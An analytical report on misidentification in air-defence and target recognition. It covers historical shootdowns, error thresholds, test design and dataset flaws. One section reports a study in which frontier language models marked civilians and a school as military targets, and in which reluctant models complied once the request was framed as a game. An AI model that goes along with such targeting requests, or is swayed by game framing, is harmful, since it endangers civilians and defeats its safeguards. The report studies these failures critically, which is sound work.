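On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying some 290 people from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system, had worked as designed. Aegis left identifying the type of aircraft to the crew, who mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. One operator had received a military IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, probably from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still interrogating the area around the airfield after the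 airliner had flown on. Shortly before firing, the captain also heard that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's data showed it climbing throughout. The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had reason to fear missing a real attack, since an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark* in May 1987. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them. The investigation lists the *Stark* among the influences on the captain's decision. But even if an attack on the *Vincennes* would have killed as many people as were on the airliner, missing the attack would have been only as bad as shooting down the airliner, and the threshold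 for firing would have been 0.5.

The base rate the crew should have used is less clear. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July. Yet in the month before the shootdown, 125 of the 150 radio challenges by US forces went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. A crew could reasonably conclude from the challenge figures that an aircraft worth challenging was probably military, but not that it was attacking. The US Department of Defense dates the latest confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping to February, so nothing in that record suggests that any of the 125 challenges involved an actual air attack. A recogniser that could correctly identify an F-14 would still not have established whether it was attacking.

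Firing was also only one of the available actions. Each action has different consequences, so each has its own threshold for certainty. A radio warning needs much less certainty than a missile launch, but it can still be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight turned as the US frigate *Halyburton* had directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and while Iran was expecting retaliation. An Iranian air-defence unit shot it down about five minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. According to the initial findings of Iran's civil aviation authority, summarised in AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the unit had recently moved and nobody had corrected for the move, so its radar directions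 were wrong by 107 degrees. Its personnel took the departing airliner for a hostile military aircraft or missile heading towards Tehran. An Iranian commander had earlier said that they mistook it for a cruise missile. A Canadian government team, in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, put the misalignment at 105 degrees and thought the operator had probably failed to notice it during about six hours in position.

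Iran had in effect set a high threshold for firing, because standing orders told the crew to hold fire until the coordination centre authorised an engagement. According to Janes (2020), the crew's message about the target never reached the centre, which had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have spotted the mistake. The crew got no answer and fired anyway. A better recogniser might not have helped if it had used the same false direction as an input. A laboratory test with correctly aligned data would not reveal this fault, so an error limit should cover the whole installed system, including how its crew sets it up.

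A false alarm in an early-warning system could lead to nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the US had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more than five missiles. The usual explanation, which rests largely on later accounts by Soviet officers, is that the system mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

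Nobody can measure the base rate of an attack that has never happened, but it is low enough that nearly all such alarms will be false even with an excellent recogniser. C_F is so large for a launch in response that no plausible performance would justify acting on the alarm alone, though the threshold for waking a commander can be low. Thompson writes in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that people usually improve computer systems by correcting mistakes that appear in use, but that nobody would be left to correct the system after a mistaken nuclear launch. He notes that officers needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that there was no attack during the moonrise false alarm of October 1960. When he wrote, some missiles in Europe could reach their targets in eight minutes.

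### Misidentifications since 2024

The closest recent case to a missile recogniser's task occurred over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s and narrowly missed a second. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation, published a year later, found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error. *Navy's Shocking Mistake*, a partisan article from Conservative Free Press, adds that the crew believed they were firing at anti-ship cruise missiles and that the ship's IFF equipment was badly degraded. It quotes the Navy's conclusion that the decision was "wrong when measured across the totality of information available".

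On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), by CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, confirmed that all six crew members had survived and said that the cause was under investigation. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* collects press reports citing unnamed officials who suspect a single Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery. If the officials are right, the case has little bearing on recognition by ground radar.

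On 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris range in Denmark fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. The official account is in dispute because, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026), evidence found by the broadcaster TV2 suggests that the target may have been a passenger plane.

Incidents like these show the harm a false alarm can do, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because no one publishes the number of aircraft that crews correctly left alone. They are also a biased sample, since an inquiry usually follows when a defender destroys a friendly aircraft, but outsiders may see only a successful attack when a missile gets through because someone classed it as an aircraft. An official who judged the harm of each mistake from public inquiries alone would probably give too little weight to misses.

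### Costs without a common unit

The threshold formula needs both costs in the same unit, but the consequences of air-defence errors have no common unit. They include deaths, lost aircraft, the use of interceptors that may be needed against a later raid, and the risk of widening a war. Elkan allows for costs other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but a decision-maker still has to weigh them against each other.

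One practical approach is to ask advisers for a range of cost estimates and check how much the decision depends on it. Suppose one adviser thinks a false alarm is 5 times as bad as a miss and another thinks it is 50 times as bad. Their thresholds are fairly close, at 0.83 and 0.98, but in the invented example their limits on the false-alarm rate are about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. A recogniser with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy both advisers, so they would not need to settle their disagreement. If the measured rate is 1 in 20,000, approval depends on which adviser's view the official accepts, and the official should say so openly.

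Some people would reject the comparison because they consider any risk to an airliner unacceptable. Taken literally, this makes C_F infinite and the threshold 1, so the crew could never fire at anything that might conceivably be an airliner. That can be a sensible rule for a battery beside a busy airport in peacetime. As a general policy, it would prevent air defence wherever airliners fly, and its supporters should at least acknowledge the misses that would result.

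It seems better for the authority that writes the rules of engagement to set the ratio in advance, in writing, for each kind of target and area. A developer shouldn't set it, because the choice is not a technical one. A crew under attack is poorly placed to do so, because its members would suffer from a miss while strangers would suffer from a false alarm. On the *Vincennes*, the rules of engagement gave the captain primary responsibility for defending his ship. The ratio can differ from one object to the next because the harm from a mistake can differ. For example, a missile heading for a city justifies a lower threshold than one heading for open desert.

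### When war changes the base rate

Suppose war breaks out and 1,000 of the 10,000 tracked objects are now missiles. The same recogniser, with 99% detection and 1% false alarms, gives 990 true alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm is now right about 92% of the time, compared with 9% before. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that base rates and costs affect the best decision rule only through a single combined ratio. A change in the number of missiles therefore shifts the rule in the same way as a change in the cost of a miss.

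A recogniser's stated confidence has the same problem. The recogniser gave the invented cruise missile a confidence of 67%, or odds of about 2 to 1. Suppose this figure was correct for a training set in which half the objects were missiles, so that the odds of meeting one were 1 to 1. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a probability to a new base rate. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the stated odds by the new odds of meeting a missile and divides by the old. In the peacetime example the new odds are about 1 to 1,000, which gives 2 to 1,000, a probability of 0.2%. In the wartime example they are 1 to 9, which gives 2 to 9, or 18%. With a threshold of 0.09, the crew should leave the object alone in peacetime and fire at it in war, even though the recogniser displays 67% both times.

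The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that missiles and other objects each look the same as before. This assumption fails in war, when fighters return low and fast from combat, sometimes with broken IFF equipment, and airliners leave their usual routes. The false-alarm rate itself may rise, by an amount that cannot be calculated from peacetime results.

People can also be wrong about the base rate. The crew of the *Vincennes* had been warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and those warnings contributed to the decision to fire. A false-alarm limit set for many missiles will be too loose on a quiet day when the crew wrongly expects an attack. The limit should therefore be set for the lowest base rate at which the weapon will be ready to fire, which may well be the rate on an ordinary day when the crew is nervous.

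### The presumption of civilian status

The law of war limits what a military can justify by weighing the harm from each kind of mistake. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to make a similar presumption about objects normally used for civilian purposes. The United States and Iran have signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Since 2023, however, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

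None of these texts specifies how much doubt is too much. When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. Engineers therefore have no agreed probability to use as the legal minimum.

The presumption still rules out some thresholds. With costs of 20 and 200, the formula recommends firing at an object that has a 90% chance of being harmless. That is acceptable if the only alternative to a missile is a decoy or debris, because no civilian is at risk. But if the object could be an airliner, a 10% chance that it is a missile can hardly remove the doubt. The requirement should therefore set a higher minimum probability that the object is a missile before firing at anything that might be a civilian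 aircraft. This minimum should be set with legal advice and should not be lowered, whatever the estimated cost of a miss. To apply this rule, the crew also needs to know how likely the object is to be civilian, so a recogniser that reports only "missile" or "not a missile" is not enough.

The crew of the *Vincennes* worked with the opposite default. Before anyone called Flight 655 an F-14, its label was "unidentified assumed hostile". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that without the F-14 report this label would have remained and the crew would probably have acted the same way. The investigating officer recommended telling Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to 14,000 feet. US Central Command rejected the proposed message,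 saying that the International Civil Aviation Organization was already handling the matter.

A tester can check whether the system defaults to "missile" or "hostile" by feeding it tracks with missing or contradictory data and recording which label appears on the crew's screen. If either label appears, the system has failed the requirement, however low its false-alarm rate on clear tracks.

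## Stating the conditions of use and testing across them

An official who sets an error limit also has to state the conditions of use, which are the sensors, viewing angles, ranges, surroundings, object types and enemy behaviour for which the official approves the system. A recogniser that misses 1% of missiles over open sea may miss far more over hills, where echoes off the ground interfere with the signal. If the conditions are vague, a developer can meet the limit by testing wherever the task is easiest.

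### Writing conditions that a tester can check

A tester cannot check a phrase such as "all weather" or "typical targets". Each condition should instead be a variable with a range, so that two people looking at the same object on the same day would agree on whether the approval covers it. For the invented air-defence radar, the list might look like this:

| Variable | Approved range (invented) |
|---|---|
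| Sensor | one radar model and software version, direction error below 1 degree |
| Distance | 5 to 80 kilometres |
| Viewing angle | any, from nose-on to tail-on |
| Surroundings | sea, flat land or hills, with rain up to 10 millimetres an hour |
| Object types | airliners, fighters, helicopters and six named types of missile |
| Objects in view at once | 1 to 20 |
| Missile flight | altitude 30 to 12,000 metres, speed 150 to 300 metres per second |
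| Reference data | no more than 12 months old |

The condition in the first row would have ruled out the misaligned radar behind the loss of Flight 752. The last row covers old data, which is easy to overlook but can do just as much harm. On 28 February 2026, a US Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people. Military Times reports that the school had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence. A perfectly accurate recogniser working from equally old images could have made the same mistake.

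Any such list will have gaps, so testers should also record details that are not on it, such as the time of day and each target's serial number. If the errors cluster, testers can use these records to look for the reason.

### From a list to a grid

The tester then divides each range into bands and treats every combination of bands as a separate cell to test. Three bands each for distance, viewing angle, surroundings and number of objects would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cells, or 486 for six types of missile. Adding three bands of altitude would raise the total to 1,458. Nobody can fly that many missiles, so the tester has to reduce the number of cells.

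Some cells describe situations that cannot occur. A radar with its antenna 10 metres above flat ground cannot see a missile flying at 60 metres until it is within about 45 kilometres, because the curve of the earth hides it. The tester can cross out the cells for missiles flying that low at longer distances. Observing ordinary traffic with the recogniser's answers hidden from the crew costs almost nothing, so testers need to ration only the missile trials.

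Pairwise testing is one way to do that. The tester picks a small number of cells in which every band of every variable appears at least once with every band of every other variable. With four variables and three bands each, nine cells are enough:

| Cell | Distance | Viewing angle | Surroundings | Objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near | nose | sea | 1 |
| 2 | near | side | flat land | 5 |
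| 3 | near | tail | hills | 20 |
| 4 | middle | nose | flat land | 20 |
| 5 | middle | side | hills | 1 |
| 6 | middle | tail | sea | 5 |
| 7 | far | nose | hills | 5 |
| 8 | far | side | sea | 20 |
| 9 | far | tail | flat land | 1 |

The nine-row test plan can expose a weakness that depends on one or two variables if each cell has enough trials, but it may miss one that depends on three. No row combines a far distance, a tail-on view and hills, so a recogniser could fail every time in those conditions and still pass the test. If engineers have reason to suspect that combination, they should add it as a tenth row.

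Testers should report results separately for each combination of conditions, because an overall average depends on how many trials they ran in each. Suppose a recogniser detects 99% of missiles over the sea and 60% over hills. With 90 trials over the sea and 10 over hills, its overall detection rate would be about 95%. With equal numbers, it would be about 80%. An official who sees the 60% can ask for a better recogniser or remove hills from the conditions of use. Removing hills is reasonable if the crew knows about it and has another way to watch them.

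### Near-duplicates in training and test data

When a recogniser classifies the same object every second, consecutive records of the flight are nearly identical. If a developer shuffles the records and sets aside 30% for testing, about 91% of the test records will have a training record from one second earlier or later. The recogniser can then score well by memorising the flight, which will not help it classify a missile on a new flight.

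The decision tree that Motyka and colleagues trained on two cruise missiles may have had the advantage of being tested on rows close to its training rows. If they chose the test rows at random, about eight in nine of them had a neighbour in the training set only half a degree away.

Developers should assign whole flights to training or testing before cutting them into records, so that records from one flight don't end up in both sets. Keeping flights apart is enough to support a claim about new flights by the same missiles at the same site. A claim about new sites requires keeping sites apart, and a claim about other missiles of the same type requires keeping individual missiles apart. If a developer makes extra images by rotating an original or adding noise to it, the copies must stay in the same set as the original.

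Someone other than the developer should hold the test set. A developer who tries 20 versions of a recogniser on the same test cases and keeps the best one has used those cases to build it, even if none of the versions was trained on them.

### Two public sets of radar images

MSTAR, a US collection of radar images of ground vehicles from the 1990s, is the usual benchmark in published research. Under its standard operating condition, researchers train a recogniser on ten military vehicle types seen at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees, then test it at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, puts the accuracy of current networks on this test at about 99%, which is not very surprising given that the depression angle changes by only two degrees.

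The extended operating conditions involve larger changes in, for instance, the viewing angle, vehicle version or amount of noise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that researchers have used more than 50 standard and extended set-ups. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, this variety prevents direct comparison between recognisers. MSTAR also leaves much of a test grid empty, because most of its public images come from one location and from 15 or 17 degrees, and some vehicle types are missing at other angles.

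Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone carried a radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, on sandstone, in woodland and on bare soil. The images cover depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, two frequency bands and four polarisations. The dataset has seven official tests. One of the standard tests adds MSTAR's ten military types to the 40 civilian ones, as *SAR-GTR* (2025) explains. The extended tests change the scene, depression angle, direction of view, frequency band or polarisation. Liu and colleagues found that methods that had done well on earlier data performed poorly under changes of angle and scene.

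ATRNet-STAR is a clear improvement, but it covers a fairly narrow range of conditions. Most flights took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain, and only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in woodland or on bare soil. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. A developer who trained on one version and tested on the other would be testing on near-copies of the training images.

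The standard 40-type test has a similar weakness, because it splits the images at random. Shaya warns that images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues' score of 96% for one network on this test is therefore probably higher than the network would score on vehicles it has never seen.

### The Air Force's missile test

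The most relevant public result for missiles comes from a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental recogniser first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing it at an oblique angle. It then received data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from nearly overhead, and was right about 25% of the time. Simpson said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" and blamed the training data.

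The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together. Two options for each give eight combinations, and the test covered two of them. It is therefore impossible to tell which change made the results worse, or whether any one of them would have been enough to do so.

Very little else about the test is public. Defense One's account does not name the program or sensors, or give the number of images. It says that the recogniser performed well in the original conditions, but not how well, and does not say whether the wrong answers were misses, false alarms or something else. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes beyond what Simpson is reported to have said.

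An officer's spoken summary of one test is not enough to estimate how such recognisers perform in general, but it gives an official good reason to ask for the stated confidence in every cell of the grid. If a recogniser is right a quarter of the time but reports 90% confidence, the crew cannot tell from that figure that conditions have changed.

### How much a change of angle costs

In a preprint of November 2026, Shaya isolated one of those variables, the depression angle, by training a standard image-recognition network on ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types at some of the four depression angles and testing it at the others. Shaya ran the experiment three times for each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three training angles. Every network had 230 images per vehicle type for training and tuning, so using more angles did not mean using more images.

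When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57%. It was 39% at a gap of 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, while guessing would give 2.5%. The results for networks trained at a single angle were as follows, with accuracy at the training angle itself in italics:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | *88.0%* | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
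| 30° | 58.5% | *87.8%* | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | *89.2%* | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | *82.8%* |

For the networks in the table, accuracy fell by an average of about 29 points over the first 15 degrees, about 19 over the next 15 and about 13 over the last 15. Shaya's summary, a loss of 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees, oversimplifies this pattern. The first drop may look larger than it is, because the figures in italics come from images held back from the training data, and near-duplicates probably raise them. Accuracy also varied widely at the same gap, ranging from 37% to 73% at 15 degrees across all 14 choices. No network exceeded 42% at 60 degrees. A developer could not use the average to decide how closely to space the angles in a reference library.

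Training at more angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15 degrees, average accuracy was 58% with one training angle and 56% with three. Tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71%, while one that divided its images between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64%. A developer who can collect only a fixed number of images should apparently take them close to the angles of use. Shaya did not test whether adding angles helps when it also adds images.

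The percentages do not apply to missiles, because they come from tests on civilian vehicles in radar images with a small training set. They may overstate wartime accuracy even for vehicles, since the same vehicles and scenes appeared in training and testing, whereas in war a new angle would often come with new surroundings. Shaya found separately that a change of scene also severely reduces accuracy. A developer of a missile recogniser could still use the same experimental design, holding back one viewing angle at a time, keeping the amount of data fixed and reporting the whole table.

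### When only some types have gaps

A class library is the set of object types for which a recogniser has reference data. The gaps in that data are likely to differ between types. An air force can measure its own aircraft from every direction, but its only images of a new enemy missile may come from a parade.

Shaya also simulated this situation by training networks on images from two depression angles and testing them at the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle, while the other ten had all 230 at the first. Shaya repeated the experiment with a different ten each time, until every type had been left out of the training images at the test angle.

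In the hardest version, the first angle was 15 degrees and the second was 60 degrees. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy there was 22.4%. When 30 types had them, accuracy on the missing ten fell to 9.0%. The network misclassified 89.5% of the missing types' images as one of the 30 types it was trained on at that angle. These made up 98% of its errors on the missing types, compared with about 77% if wrong answers had been chosen at random. Shaya's explanation is that the network treats a 60-degree image's appearance as evidence that the vehicle is one of those 30 types. The effect was smaller when the two angles were closer. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7% with a 30-degree gap and from 71.0% to 68.6% with a 15-degree gap.

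An overall score would have hidden the problem because it would have risen. The 30 covered types scored 68.6% at 60 degrees, so if all types were equally common, overall accuracy would have increased from 22% to about 54%.

The preprint records which type the network chose but not how confident it was, so it does not support Shaya's description of the errors as confident misidentifications. The network also had no option to answer "unknown". It remains to be shown whether its stated confidence would have revealed the gap.

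A developer should hand over a table that shows how many training examples each object type has at each viewing angle. Testers should start with the angles at which one type has no examples but the others do, particularly if the missing type is an enemy missile and the others are airliners.

### Bad weather and the Maven figures

Maven is the Pentagon's system for finding and classifying targets in satellite, drone and radar data. Its accuracy was roughly 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times still cited these figures in its coverage of the 2026 war with Iran, but by then Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, so they are weak evidence about the present system. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, has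 noted that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

The 60% also depends on the weather in the test. If a quarter of the images were taken in bad weather and Maven was right on 30% of those, it must have been right on about 70% of the rest. In a winter campaign where three-quarters of the images were taken in bad weather, the same system would score 40%. Military Times does not say how well the analysts did in bad weather, so the figures cannot show whether bad weather affects the software more than it affects people.

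### General-purpose models asked to pick targets

Armed forces have also started to use models not built specifically for recognition. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), large language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and the US military is adopting them much faster than anyone can test them for such work.

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, was published on 17 November by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Jaff and Ozerov asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. They report that the models usually complied and often targeted civilians, and that reluctant models complied once they had reason to think it was a game. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military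 Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of them marked targets when simply asked.

One of the three tests used real satellite images of Minab. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that the researchers counted the school as a target if a model's box covered the building or its marked point fell inside the building's outline. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says each model had 32 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them, and OpenAI's models never did. When the researchers called the task a game, Opus 5.5 marked the school 23 times and three OpenAI models marked it 9, 11 and 13 times.

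These results show more about willingness than about recognition. The word "game" gave OpenAI's models no new information about the building, so their earlier score of zero cannot mean that they had reliably recognised a school. The study also measured the share of responses that mark at least one target, but this does not separate correct marks from wrong ones. Vals AI did not assess accuracy in real targeting, and it tested public models without the legal checks and human review that would normally accompany them. The study provides no evidence that any of these models contributed to the strike on the school.

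The wording of the request is a condition of use for these models, though not for a radar recogniser. On the synthetic drone images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of responses to a plain request and 92% when the researchers called the task a game, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). The version of the model matters as well. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of responses to satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. An official who approved such a model would have to fix both the wording and the version, and require new tests if either changed.

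Anthropic replied that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do this. It said it had begun work on further safeguards before the study appeared, and that the study assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses in the study and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said its models are not intended for these purposes. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek responded to Bloomberg. These replies mostly concern who may use the models and for what, which would not help an official who has permission to use one. Anthropic's spokesperson did address that case, telling TechCrunch that even in authorised settings today's frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

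### Filling gaps with simulated data

Simulation is an obvious way to cover conditions that have no test data, since a developer cannot photograph an enemy's missile from every angle in every kind of weather. But it is unclear how well results on simulated data predict performance on real missiles.

Liu and colleagues report that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in the background, the echoes from the target and speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. They add that researchers usually simulate an obstruction by blanking out part of the image, which does not look like a vehicle partly hidden by real trees. A recogniser may learn these differences along with the vehicles.

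Testers can compare a recogniser's accuracy on simulated and measured images wherever both exist. The public SAMPLE dataset pairs simulated and measured images of some of the MSTAR vehicles for this purpose. If a recogniser trained on simulated images is right on 90% of new simulated images but only 60% of measured ones, the tester should not assume 90% accuracy in cells that have no measured images. This comparison is impossible for the newest enemy missiles, for which developers most need simulation.

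The problem is worse if the same simulator produces both the training and the test data. A high score may then show only that the recogniser has learned how the simulator represents missiles. This doubt applies to the 88% accuracy that Bhutia and colleagues reported on tracks they had generated themselves.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a recogniser keeps missing simulated missiles seen tail-on in rain, the tester can use one of the few real trials to check those conditions. The check is worthwhile even though the fault may turn out to be in the simulator. If the recogniser catches every simulated missile, an official should still want some real trials before approving it.

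### Unknown types and a changing enemy

Some objects in wartime will belong to no type in the library. A developer can estimate how the recogniser will classify them by leaving one known type at a time out of training. With six missile types, the developer trains six versions of the recogniser, each without examples of one type, and tests each version on the omitted type.

Ordinary accuracy cannot be used to score tests on unfamiliar types, because the right name is not among the recogniser's possible outputs. The tester should look at which wrong name it gives. If it labels an unfamiliar cruise missile as another cruise missile, a crew deciding whether to fire still has the information it needs. If it labels the missile as an airliner, that counts as a miss. The tester should also check unfamiliar harmless types, because labelling a new business jet as a missile is a false alarm.

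This method probably gives optimistic results. Missile types often come in families, so a version trained without one variant may recognise it from its relatives. Leaving out a whole family at a time is a harder and more realistic test. Even then, a completely new design may resemble none of the types available for the experiment.

An enemy can also change how familiar objects look. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it suggests that results from targets in plain view poorly predict performance at the front line. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys, who said that Russian vehicles with an altered appearance no longer looked like a recogniser's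 training images. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrained on new images.

Results against deception go out of date quickly, and old results can overstate or understate the system's current performance. A red team independent of the developer should prepare the deception cases and keep them out of the training data. Testers should date the results and report them separately from those for ordinary conditions. The conditions of use should also name events, such as the first confirmed sighting of a new decoy, that suspend approval until testers have repeated the affected tests.

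## Checking which features the recogniser relies on

A recogniser can do well in every cell of a test grid for the wrong reason. If a developer collected all the images of missile launchers at one site and all the images of ordinary trucks at another, the recogniser could tell them apart by the ground they stand on. The ground would then be what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. More test images from the same two sites would not expose it.

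People often illustrate the danger of relying on the wrong features with a story about tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, concludes that it probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. It seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The versions differ on the decade, the nationality of the tanks and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed, and none can be traced to a first-hand report.

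The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question about real research. In the early 1960s, a team at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting, after a talk on work of this kind, that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suspicion, and the team was already studying ways to remove overall brightness from its images. The Army then classified the team's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have settled the matter.

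Researchers have found real networks that rely on shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that relied on markers that differed between hospitals rather than on the patients' lungs.

### Hiding the object

The simplest control requires no knowledge of the network's weights:

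1. Train a network on the full images and measure its accuracy on the test images.
2. Cover the object with a blank square in every training and test image, then train and test a new network on the covered images.
3. Blank out everything outside the square instead, then train and test a third network.
4. Compare each result with the accuracy of guessing.

If the network in step 2 does clearly better than guessing, the background helps identify the class. The square must be the same size in every image, because a square fitted to each object would reveal the object's size. The square's position can also be a clue if the objects are not always in the centre.

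Shaya ran these controls on the two public sets of radar images of vehicles, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR:

| Test | Full image | Vehicle hidden | Only the square around the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard 40-type test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the blank square left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, but the network picked the right vehicle out of ten nearly three-quarters of the time. Other researchers had warned about MSTAR's background since 2004. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the people who collected MSTAR often recorded all the images of a vehicle type against the same background.

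ATRNet-STAR covers several scenes, but accuracy was still 63.3% with the vehicle hidden. The position of the square explains very little of this, because a network that saw only the position scored 5.2%. The near-duplicates in the random split probably explain more, since they are likely to show the same patch of ground.

Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images of vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy on full images fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. Removing everything outside a square around the vehicle raised it to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the networks. But accuracy on the square alone had also fallen, from 94.7% to 30.8%, so the visible background outside it accounts for only a small part of the loss.

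One possible reason is that the square contained a lot of ground. It was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR is 45 by 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of the visible area was typically not the vehicle. The 87.3% in the standard test therefore does not isolate what a network can learn from the vehicle alone. A tester could isolate this better by cutting closely around each object, but the shape of the cut would then give the network information about the object.

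Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With full images, it scored the same as the ordinary network on MSTAR and half a point higher on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle hidden, it beat the ordinary network by about 6 points on MSTAR and 4 on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background than the ordinary network does. The experiment shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else to use, but that is reason enough not to assume that pretraining stops a network from relying on the background.

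Shaya is the preprint's only author but has published the code. Work by other groups supports the MSTAR result. The ATRNet-STAR results need independent confirmation, particularly the comparison with SARATR-X, which used one pretrained model and one way of adapting it.

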